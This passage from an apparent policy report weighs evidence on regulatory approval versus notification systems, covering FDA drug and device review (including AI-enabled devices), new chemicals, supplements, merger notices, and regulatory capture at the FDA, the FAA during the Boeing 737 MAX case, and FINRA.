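The economists' count of deaths is less convincing. It came from reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and such reports miss many cases. For the arthritis drug Vioxx, they counted 1,349 deaths, while an FDA epidemiologist estimated 27,000 to 55,000. The economists assumed that each fatal heart attack shortened a life by about 16 years. At that rate, even 27,000 deaths would mean more than 430,000 lost years, which exceeds their highest estimate of the years gained from all the faster reviews. Another FDA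 official disputed the epidemiologist's method, and a slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway. Even so, a favourable judgment of years of faster reviews shouldn't depend this heavily on how one counts deaths from a single drug.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn suspected that FDA reviewers facing a deadline may approve a drug before they have finished evaluating it. Their 2008 study found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA then pointed out errors in their data, and Carpenter published a correction.

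Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the most severe type of warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs, according to the corrected figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few warnings can change the comparison considerably.

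Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues revisited the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) and found that FDA decisions cluster just before the deadlines. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this analysis also contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so his employer had an interest in the answer, but the objections are specific enough for others to check.

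*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) also found the deadline pattern, after following all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near a deadline had a rate of later safety problems 1.9 times that of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The period overlaps with Carpenter's, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so speed alone is unlikely to be the cause. Perhaps strong applications pass quickly, while difficult ones take all the available time and have more undetected risks. If so, a later deadline would prevent little harm.

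If deadlines do cause mistakes, notification with a waiting period would be more prone to these mistakes than approval. An FDA reviewer who has doubts can miss the target date, and the drug stays off the market. Under notification, the company could release the product once the waiting period ended, even if the reviewer still had doubts.

### What approval misses

Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, Downing and colleagues also found that 32% of these drugs had at least one serious safety problem that emerged after FDA approval. Medical Xpress (2017) reports 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 public safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first problem was 4.2 years.

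Small, short trials are much of the reason that safety problems emerge after approval. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A new warning doesn't prove that the approval was a mistake, because doctors can often keep using the drug with more care. Only three of 222 drugs were withdrawn from the market for safety reasons, but without data on the drugs the FDA rejected, we can't tell how much its review contributed to this low number.

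The gaps are larger when the FDA accepts earlier evidence. Under accelerated approval, it can allow a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while the company continues its trials. Downing and colleagues found that such drugs had safety problems at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. More recently, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. The 69% isn't comparable with Downing's 32% because it includes routine additions to label warnings. Six of the 52 drugs received boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons.

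The FDA later gave full approval to 33 of the 52 cancer drugs, and 11 were no longer on the market for their original use. Patients with a fatal cancer may reasonably accept those odds. Accelerated approval also shows that a regulator can keep its veto and still allow a product's release before the evidence is complete, as long as the company must keep producing evidence.

### How much proof to require

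Clinical trials can lead a regulator into both kinds of error, because a useless drug may look effective by luck and a useful one may fail. The usual standard allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked whether that figure should be the same for every disease. They looked for the threshold with the lowest expected cost, where

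expected cost = P(useless) × P(it passes) × cost of approving it + P(useful) × P(it fails) × cost of rejecting it.

They estimated the relative harms of the two errors from data on the burden of each disease in the United States. In the 2015 version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the best threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which they assumed no existing therapy. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found that the usual 2.5% was too lenient.

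An invented example illustrates what a 27.9% threshold would mean. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, half of them useful, in trials large enough to detect a useful drug 80% of the time at the 2.5% threshold. If the threshold changes but the trials stay the same size, the results are roughly as follows.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useful drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
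| 2.5% | 400 | 13 |
| 27.9% | 493 | 140 |

The looser standard approves 93 more useful drugs and 127 more useless ones. People who will soon die without treatment might accept that trade. However, the calculation depends on how much harm a useless drug is assumed to do, and side effects may be only part of that harm. Patients may forgo a better treatment, insurers pay for drugs that don't work, and companies have less reason to find out which of the 633 approved drugs do.

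In February 2026, the FDA loosened the standard in a different way, by reducing the default number of main trials from two to one. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, still expect supporting evidence alongside the single trial. The law had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, and BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, noted that many recent drugs had already reached the market with one main trial. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

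A useless drug with a 2.5% (one in 40) chance of passing a single trial has a one in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. Supporting evidence, such as results in a related disease, should narrow that difference, by an amount that varies by drug. The new default also applies to most drugs alike, whereas the argument from expected costs supports a looser standard for some diseases and a stricter one for others.

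The FDA has also drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, in which researchers formally combine new results with what they knew beforehand. Such trials could need fewer patients when much is already known. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) approves of the agency's decision to describe that earlier knowledge as information from before the study rather than as subjective belief, which is how people sometimes describe it. Both changes are too recent to have produced data on safety.

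In an emergency, the harm from waiting for proof can outweigh every other consideration. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study, estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". That estimate is little help in deciding how fast the FDA should review ordinary drugs, such as arthritis pills, because a vaccine also protects people who never take it.

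### Knowledge as a result of approval

The AI Now Institute argues that these studies count drugs, deaths and months but miss one of approval's main effects, which is that people now know far more about which medicines work. It credits the idea to Amy Kapczynski, one of its advisers, who wrote that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Since 1962 companies have had to run trials to show that a drug works, where before they could simply claim it, and some of what they learn becomes public through labels and databases. A 2007 law also required the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs.

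The AI Now Institute argues that proof of benefit matters as much as proof of safety, because nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what the product achieves. The institute also argues that the FDA has the most leverage before a product goes on sale and much less afterwards, which would explain why the agency gets its best information while it can still refuse approval.

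Economists can accept much of this. Peltzman himself considered whether independent proof might be a public good, which private evaluators can't easily sell because people who haven't paid can use it too. In that case, the amendments could have increased demand for new drugs enough to raise their number. The number fell, but a count of new drugs doesn't measure what doctors gained by knowing more about existing ones.

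It is harder to say how much of the knowledge came from the law. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's standards developed alongside changes in pharmacology and experimental method, and that cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, strongly influenced its system of phased trials. University and government scientists might have gone on improving drug trials even if the FDA had no power to block drugs. It is less clear that companies would have paid for large trials of their own products, because a failed trial can ruin sales of a successful drug. The AI Now Institute's argument rests mainly on history and expert judgement, and it includes no attempt like Peltzman's to estimate what would have happened without the law. The argument is plausible, but nobody knows whether the knowledge was worth the loss of the drugs that companies abandoned because the required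 proof cost too much.

### Products outside medicine

Even for drugs, the evidence on the effects of approval rules is weak. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a summary of work by Philipson and colleagues, notes that no company could win approval for a product with studies as weak as those of the FDA's own policies. Congress changed the rules for the whole country at once, so researchers have had to compare different periods, different countries, or drugs that all went through the same agency. The 1962 amendments also introduced proof of effectiveness, unlimited review time and control over trials together. Peltzman estimated their combined effect, so a legislature that wanted only one of these powers couldn't use his result to determine the effect of that power alone.

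The figures are harder still to apply to other products. When a drug does harm, it usually harms the person who took it, so researchers can compare patients who took it with similar patients who didn't. If a product mainly harms people who don't use it, or does harm only when a criminal uses it, there may be no such group to compare. Withdrawals and boxed warnings would then be poor measures of safety.

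The cost of delay in drug review doesn't carry over to software either, so Philipson and colleagues' dollar estimate applies only to drugs. A drug's formula stays the same for decades, so a review that is six months shorter gives patients six more months of a treatment that may have no substitute. A software product may be obsolete within a year, so a six-month delay could take up half of its useful life.

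After the FDA approves a drug, doctors decide whether to prescribe it and insurers can refuse to pay for it. The AI Now Institute describes this as a second line of defence when the agency's review has been too weak. The safety record of American medicines after 1962 therefore reflects the decisions of doctors and insurers as well as the FDA's, and none of these studies measured how well approval would work for a product that people can buy and use without a doctor or an insurer.

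## What happened where notice was enough: devices, chemicals, supplements and mergers

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the FDA did not object in time. That rule no longer exists, so medicines offer no recent evidence on how it works. Congress chose notices for several other activities, and four of these systems have run long enough to compare, although they differ more than you would expect from the shared term "notification".

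| What the company files | How long it waits | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) for a medical device | Until the FDA decides | The device stays off the market |
| Notice of a new chemical, 1976 to 2016 | 90 days, or up to 180 if officials extend the review | The company can make the chemical |
| Notice of a new chemical since 2016 | Until officials decide, with the same target dates | The company can't make the chemical |
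| Notice of a new ingredient in a dietary supplement | 75 days | The supplement can go on sale |
| Notice of a large merger | Usually 30 days, longer if officials ask for documents | The companies can merge |

### Devices that resemble other devices

The 510(k) process requires less of a company than drug approval does, because the new device only has to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. To meet this legal test, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that leave it at least as safe and raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness (Kim 2026, *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*).

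The predicate can come from any manufacturer and may itself have been cleared through a 510(k). A new device can therefore depend on a chain of comparisons that ends with a product sold before 1976, when manufacturers didn't have to show the FDA that a device was safe. Each device may differ only slightly from the one before it, but the changes add up. A company can also cite several predicates for one device. DePuy's ASR XL hip replacement had six, none of which had all the features it combined.

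The lighter test saves companies money. A survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, cited in *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), put the average cost of getting through the FDA at $24 million for a 510(k) and $75 million for full approval, which generally requires clinical evidence. The companies had a reason to overstate the costs, but the gap between the two routes is probably real.

Critics of the 510(k) often cite recalls. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA judged could cause serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through the 510(k), 21 (19%) had come through full approval, and 8 (7%) had been exempt from review. The paper concluded that the process needed reform.

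These figures are shares of recalls, so to compare the routes we also need to know how many devices came through each. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, the FDA was putting only about 1% of devices through full approval. On that figure, fully approved devices had 19 times as many dangerous recalls as their share of devices would suggest, presumably because the FDA reserves full approval for devices that can kill when they fail. Kim's count for 2016 to 2025 is very different, at about 750 clearances by 510(k) and 200 full approvals a quarter. If the same proportions held earlier, each route's share of recalls almost exactly matched its share of devices. The recall figures therefore show that the 510(k) lets dangerous devices through, but not that full approval would have caught them.

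### The cost of being first

A company whose device has no close predecessor can't easily use the 510(k) and may also face a longer review. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device through full approval waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. She estimated that the extra delay cost more than 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market. Her sample covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

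Stern found that the FDA's approval times had little to do with how novel a device was and depended more on whether companies and reviewers knew what the application had to contain. Small companies seem to have avoided going first. The share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

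If uncertainty about the requirements causes much of the delay, the FDA could shorten reviews by publishing them earlier, without lowering them. That would be harder for a product so new that nobody yet knows which tests matter.

### When the FDA lightened its own rules

The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower risk class. Rogers used these moves to study what happens when a product goes from full approval to the 510(k), or from the 510(k) to no review. He compared the change in each reclassified type with the change over the same years in similar types that the FDA had not moved. If both groups had been changing in similar ways before the move, a later difference between them is probably due to the lighter rule.

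On its own initiative, the FDA moved twelve device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from full approval to the 510(k). Companies then filed 140% to 337% more patents and device submissions than expected from the comparison groups, starting from about eight patents and one submission a year for each type. Entry by companies new to the FDA rose by 600%, from about one new company per device type every ten years to about seven. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise by a statistically significant amount, although with only twelve device types the study could have missed a moderate increase.

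More surprisingly, reports of serious harm fell for devices that left the 510(k) altogether, and the price of outpatient procedures that used them fell by 32%. Rogers attributes the fall in harm to liability. In the 1990s a company could often defend itself in court by showing that the FDA had cleared its device, and it lost that defence when the FDA stopped reviewing the device. The improvement was concentrated in large companies, which have assets to lose, as Shavell's analysis of liability would predict. A later round of deregulation, after courts had already removed the defence, had no detectable effect on safety.

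In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, questioned the injury data in an earlier version of the study. He pointed out that the FDA's database of injury reports didn't include manufacturers' reports until 1996, shortly before many devices lost their review, so the earlier figures may be a poor guide to what would have happened had review continued. Rogers has since found consistent results using other measures, such as serious events as a share of all reports and, where insurance data allow, per procedure. These results help, but they don't make up for the missing early data.

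Fiedler also doubts that the findings for the twelve types would hold for other high-risk devices, because the FDA chose unusual types to reclassify. Rogers limits his claims to established, lower-risk devices within each class. He finds that lighter review works best once engineers have learned how a type of device fails and written standards to prevent it. Reclassifying a device before then can increase both innovation and harm.

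### AI-enabled devices and what the 510(k) tests

Kim counts 1,247 AI-enabled devices, of which the FDA cleared 1,195 (96%) through 510(k), the lighter route, and placed only 16 in the highest risk class. By June 2026 the total had reached about 1,450, according to the Congressional Research Service, and most were tools for radiology, cardiology or neurology. The FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images.

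Kim describes the 510(k) as having no testing requirement, while the Congressional Research Service lists performance testing among the things the FDA compares. Much of this disagreement comes from the law, which lets reviewers ask for clinical or scientific data, but only what they need to decide whether two devices are equivalent. They must also consider the least burdensome way of showing it. A developer might therefore submit figures on how accurately its software reads stored scans, without a trial showing that patients do better when doctors use it. Kim cites a 2024 study which found that companies had disclosed a clinical trial for only 3% of the authorised AI devices, though some may have run trials without disclosing them.

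Equivalence is also a weaker guide for AI than for ordinary hardware, because two AI models with the same design and training data may not behave as similarly as two catheters of the same material and dimensions. In one experiment Kim describes, researchers repeatedly retrained a language model called BERT, changing only the random starting values of its last layer. The accuracy of the resulting models varied by tens of percentage points. A finding that two models have the same technological characteristics is therefore weak evidence that they perform equally well.

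In 2020 the FDA cleared WRDensity, which uses AI to assess breast density from scans, through a chain of predicates that includes non-AI products and goes back at least to 1991. The risk classes are also coarse because they depend mainly on a device's purpose. A program that analyses snoring and one that assesses strokes both count as moderate-risk.

In a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for reading medical images, 70 were less accurate on data from outside their original training and validation sets, a few by more than 20%. Nobody has estimated how many patients, if any, were injured as a result. But the findings do suggest that a developer's own results are an unreliable basis for clearance, even for a product with one narrow task.

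NTIA nonetheless suggested in 2024 that the FDA's premarket notification process could be instructive for "limited risk" AI systems. It acknowledged that the burden might slow or discourage development.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 created a true notification system. A company had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about a new chemical 90 days before making it, and could then begin unless the agency intervened. The company had to hand over the safety data it had, but didn't have to produce more. To require tests, the EPA generally had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it, which was hard to do without tests.

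The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of companies' notices contained any health or safety test data, by the EPA's own estimate. Officials mostly predicted a new chemical's hazards from those of chemicals with a similar structure. Their reviews still led to action to reduce the risks of roughly one in nine of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted by then. Nobody knows how many of the rest were safe and how many the agency knew too little about to stop.

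Congress reversed the default rule in 2016. A company now can't start producing a new chemical until the EPA makes an affirmative finding on it. If the agency misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. Congress had made a similar change to the 1938 drug rule in 1962, but chemical companies, unlike drug companies, still don't have to run a standard set of tests.

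The law took effect immediately, before the EPA had the staff to carry it out. By early 2017, about 600 chemicals were awaiting review, according to the agency. The Government Accountability Office reported in a 2023 audit that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA finished fewer than 10% of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days, partly because of poor workforce planning.

When a new chemical would have replaced a more dangerous one, those delays reduce safety by keeping the older chemical in use longer. But the EPA can no longer let a chemical through simply by running out of time. The audit measured how long reviews took and didn't count illnesses, so it doesn't show whether the stricter rule has justified the delays.

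### Supplements and a notice that most products avoid

The law on dietary supplements requires much less. Under a 1994 act, a company has to notify the FDA only if its product contains an ingredient that nobody sold in a supplement in the United States before October 15, 1994. Ingredients already present in food in the same chemical form are exempt. In the notice, the company has to explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe. For every other supplement, the company files no safety evidence before sale. To take a supplement off the market, the FDA has to prove that it is unsafe or otherwise illegal.

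Ephedra, a stimulant herb sold for weight loss, shows how slowly this can work. Because it was on sale before 1994, companies did not have to notify the FDA before selling it. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997, after reports of heart attacks and strokes, but did not ban it until 2004. Meanwhile, Metabolife, a large seller, had received thousands of customer complaints and not passed them on to the FDA. Congress did not require supplement companies to report serious harm until 2006, so while ephedra was on the market the FDA had no pre-sale filing to review and no reliable reports of harm.

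The overall harm is harder to judge. Andrew Geller and colleagues, mostly at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimated in 2015 that supplements sent about 23,000 Americans a year to emergency rooms. Many of these cases involved heart symptoms in young adults who had taken weight-loss or energy products. The total also includes children who swallowed pills unsupervised and older people who choked on them, and reviewing the ingredients would not have prevented those accidents. Since roughly half of American adults take supplements, the rate per user is low. Requiring proof for every vitamin pill would delay many harmless products, while a narrower rule for stimulants might prevent much of the serious harm.

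### Mergers that no longer needed a notice

Mergers provide the best evidence on notification, because Congress removed the duty to notify for some deals and kept it for others. Before 1976, rival companies often merged quietly, and by the time officials noticed, the businesses were hard to separate. Senator Philip Hart complained that officials learned of deals from the newspapers.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), and then wait before merging. Under the procedure described in FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, the agency handling the case can demand more documents in a "second request" within the first 30 days. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied. If the agency takes no action by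 then, they may merge. The notice doesn't change which mergers are legal, and an agency has to bring a legal challenge to stop companies that won't abandon the deal.

Most deals go through with little trouble. In fiscal year 2025, companies reported 2,006 transactions. The agencies issued second requests for 41, or 2.1% of those eligible. They took action against 18 mergers, only two of which fell outside the notice requirement.

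In 2001 Congress raised the main size threshold for merger notification from $10 million to $50 million, and notifications fell by 70%, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied how companies reacted by comparing newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still required notice. Within each group, he compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm consumers, with other mergers. A booming economy would have increased mergers in all four categories, so a rise only in newly exempt mergers between competitors would suggest that the exemption was the cause.

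Wollmann found that investigations of the deals newly exempt from notice fell almost to zero, although the agencies could still legally challenge them, and that mergers between competitors increased sharply. He concludes that the notice requirement had been deterring companies from proposing such mergers. If so, counting only the mergers that officials block leaves out most of the requirement's effect.

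Companies also changed their behavior in response to the rule. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found that mergers with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% after 2001, relative to those with published prices. An exempt deal is harder for officials to notice when the company doesn't disclose its price.

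A later study of the same reform, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, also finds a shift toward deals within the same industry, but the results differ greatly between goods-producing and service industries. It finds a shift toward larger deals too, which is odd if companies were mainly exploiting an exemption for small ones. Perhaps some small deals dropped out of the data when companies stopped publishing deal prices.

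Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that Wollmann had not measured how the extra mergers between competitors affected competition. Some could have made the companies more efficient, so an increase in mergers does not necessarily mean more harm.

Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* tracked about 4,000 changes in the ownership of kidney dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017. Companies had to report only about half of them. When a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in close to 90% of cases. It almost never did so for purchases exempt from reporting, even when the buyer ended up owning every clinic in the area. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their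 hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

Wollmann estimates that requiring a notice for every dialysis merger would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits, mainly from longer lives, at a cost to the agencies of $10 million. He leaves out the companies' filing costs, but even at $100,000 for each of the roughly 2,000 exempt purchases, these would total $200 million, about a tenth of the benefit. The result may not carry over to industries that compete on price. Medicare sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality, and a loss of competition can lead to patient deaths.

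### Why some notices worked better than others

Merger officials can learn much of what they need from the filing and the documents they request. They know the companies' market shares before the deal closes and have a reasonable idea of what happens when competitors combine. Chemical reviewers before 2016 had three times as long but usually had no test results. A waiting period helps only if the notice contains evidence or officials can demand evidence before the period ends.

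A notification system also needs enough staff to review the notices. Reported mergers nearly doubled between 2020 and 2022, from 1,637 to 3,152, while the share that drew a second request fell from 3.0% to 1.6%, according to the FTC and DOJ. That is about 50 in-depth reviews in both years. The extra deals may have been harmless, or the staff may have been able to handle only about 50 reviews, in which case some harmful deals may have gone ahead without one.

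Officials who find a problem also need a practical way to act on it. Both the merger agencies and the FDA's supplement staff have to prove their case, but the merger agencies can do so before the companies combine, using the companies' own documents. For most supplements, the FDA has to build its case after the product is on sale, and in the ephedra years it also lacked the reports of harm.

Data collected after release can partly make up for a light review. Rogers could study deregulated devices because the FDA collects injury reports, and Wollmann could detect harm from dialysis mergers because clinics' patient outcomes were recorded. NTIA suggests that a similar incident database could help with AI, though it warns that vague reporting rules could flood it with reports. The data also need to arrive while officials can still act. The dialysis figures came years after the mergers, when separating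 the clinics would have been difficult.

Much of the harm in these cases came from products and mergers that were exempt from notice. Ephedra was exempt from the supplement notice because it was already on sale, and the harmful dialysis mergers were exempt because each clinic was small. A size threshold works badly when size is a poor measure of harm, and companies know where the threshold is. Wollmann proposes requiring notice of small deals too, on a shorter form, which would cost companies little and still let officials see the deal before it closes.

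## Regulatory capture in drug review, aviation and finance

People use the word "capture" for at least three problems. Established companies may use rules to keep rivals out. A regulator may rely on the industry for money or expertise until it can no longer check what companies tell it. Politicians may also steer a regulator's decisions to help companies they like and hurt others. These problems need different remedies. For example, banning officials from taking jobs in the industry does not help an agency that has too few engineers.

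According to a review by Wallach, Carpenter and Moss complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that most people who allege capture make no rigorous effort to prove it.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of how industries use regulation to keep out competitors in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules mainly benefit the industry. Companies seek rules instead of cash from the government, he reasoned, because new companies would enter the industry to share a subsidy, while a rule that limits entry keeps the gains for existing companies. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

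Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. He also noted that federal control over deposit insurance had cut the entry of new banks by 60%, and that the number of licensed trucking companies kept falling while the freight they carried grew enormously.

Voters put up with such rules because each loses little. Stigler put the cost of limits on oil imports at at least $5 billion a year, about $25 per American. Few people would organise a campaign over $25, but the oil companies had billions at stake. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

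Another ProMarket article argues that Stigler overstated his case when he said this happened "as a rule". Congress opened the airline industry to new carriers in 1978 although most of the large airlines opposed it. Regulation also doesn't always favour the biggest companies. In Stigler's own figures on oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. Small companies did better because they had more influence in politics than in the market.

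### How a neutral regulator can favour large companies

Large drug companies have tended to get faster approvals from the FDA, which would be a sign of capture under Stigler's theory. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed that the same pattern can arise when no company has political influence.

In his model, the regulator watches the results of trials and keeps updating its estimate of how dangerous a drug is. The harm observed by time *t* is

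*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*),

where *μ* is the drug's true danger and *σz*(*t*) is random noise. Approving a dangerous drug would damage the regulator's reputation, and a later recall would not repair it, so the regulator waits until more information is no longer worth the delay. It reaches that point sooner with a company whose earlier drugs it has reviewed, because it starts with less uncertainty. This advantage of familiarity can outweigh a safety record somewhat worse than average.

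The first companies to treat a disease gain a separate advantage because patients stop pressing the regulator once they have a treatment, which weakens the pressure to approve each later drug. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease and each new drug cures half of those who still have it. The first drug cures 5,000 people, the second 2,500 and the third 1,250. The second drug would have to cure everyone still ill to match the first one's benefit. Large companies often enter a market early, so they also gain from this.

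Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested these explanations on 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA from 1979 to 2000, including some it had not approved. Familiarity and early entry accounted for up to 70% of the large companies' advantage, and familiarity alone for 30% to 55%. The researchers also collected data on companies' lobbying budgets and found no consistent sign that political clout shortened reviews.

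*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, 2010) examined 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and found that later entrants for a given disease waited longer for approval. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months of review. The effect varied by disease but not by company, which fits pressure from patients better than lobbying by producers. It also seems to have grown after the 1962 amendments strengthened the FDA's veto.

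These studies don't rule out capture at the FDA, because lobbying budgets are a crude measure of influence and at least 30% of the large companies' advantage remains unexplained. But they show that faster approvals for large companies are poor evidence of capture. A small company that waits longer is worse off whatever the cause, and Carpenter concludes that even strict insulation from politics would not eliminate the large companies' advantage.

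### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Aviation is a better case for studying dependence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before airlines can fly it, so it holds a veto like the FDA's. But it has never had enough engineers to check every part of a design, and for decades it has let company employees do some of the checking. Under its Organization Designation Authorization system, the FAA delegates this work to a unit inside the manufacturer. The manufacturer pays the unit's members, and the FAA supervises them. An FAA office of a few dozen people supervised the roughly 1,500 members of Boeing's unit.

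Delegation gives the work to people who know the aircraft well, and American aviation became very safe under it. But the FAA may learn only what the company's staff think it needs to know.

The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amendment to the existing certificate. Its new MCAS software relied on one sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more control over the tail than it had first described to the FAA. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

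The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness. It also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that the regulations were at fault if an aircraft could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

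The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it also found that the FAA's guidance did not properly address new technology in old designs, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Boeing unit that checked the aircraft for the FAA was not structured to ensure that its staff were independent enough of the company.

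These findings are stronger evidence that the regulator depended on Boeing than that it favoured Boeing. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged. Officials can be loyal to the public and still be deceived, especially if the company employs most of the engineers. The power to refuse approval is little use against a danger that nobody has explained to them.

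In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve each employee who does delegated work, and managers who pressure those employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of software that can alter an aircraft's flight path. The FAA must also examine a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react to a critical new feature before it delegates the checks on that feature.

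An expert panel that the act created reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made interference less likely, though managers could still retaliate against the unit's members. As of June 2026, two of the Department of Transportation OIG's 14 recommendations were still open. One is that the FAA update its rule on new technology in existing aircraft models, where the MAX exposed a gap.

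### Finance and FINRA

Banking regulators have far more people for this kind of work. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators track hundreds of figures for each bank every quarter. Having many examiners didn't prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Officials had tested how housing lenders would cope in a downturn, but not one in which house prices fell so steeply.

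Strict financial rules can also exclude small companies. Peltzman, who estimated the cost of the 1962 drug amendments, argues that the expensive new rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 drove many small banks out of business (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022)). However, more than half of American commercial banks had already disappeared between the mid-1980s and 2010, so the act can't explain the whole decline.

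The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation, regulates American stockbrokers. Almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public has to join it. FINRA writes rules, sets exams for brokers, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Most of its money comes from member fees based on things such as revenue and trading volume. It therefore doesn't depend on Congress for a budget and can pay its staff more than the government does, but it is funded by the firms it polices.

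Two safeguards are meant to keep FINRA independent. Its board must have more public members than industry members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can inspect it. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A private regulator for another industry could face the same limit.

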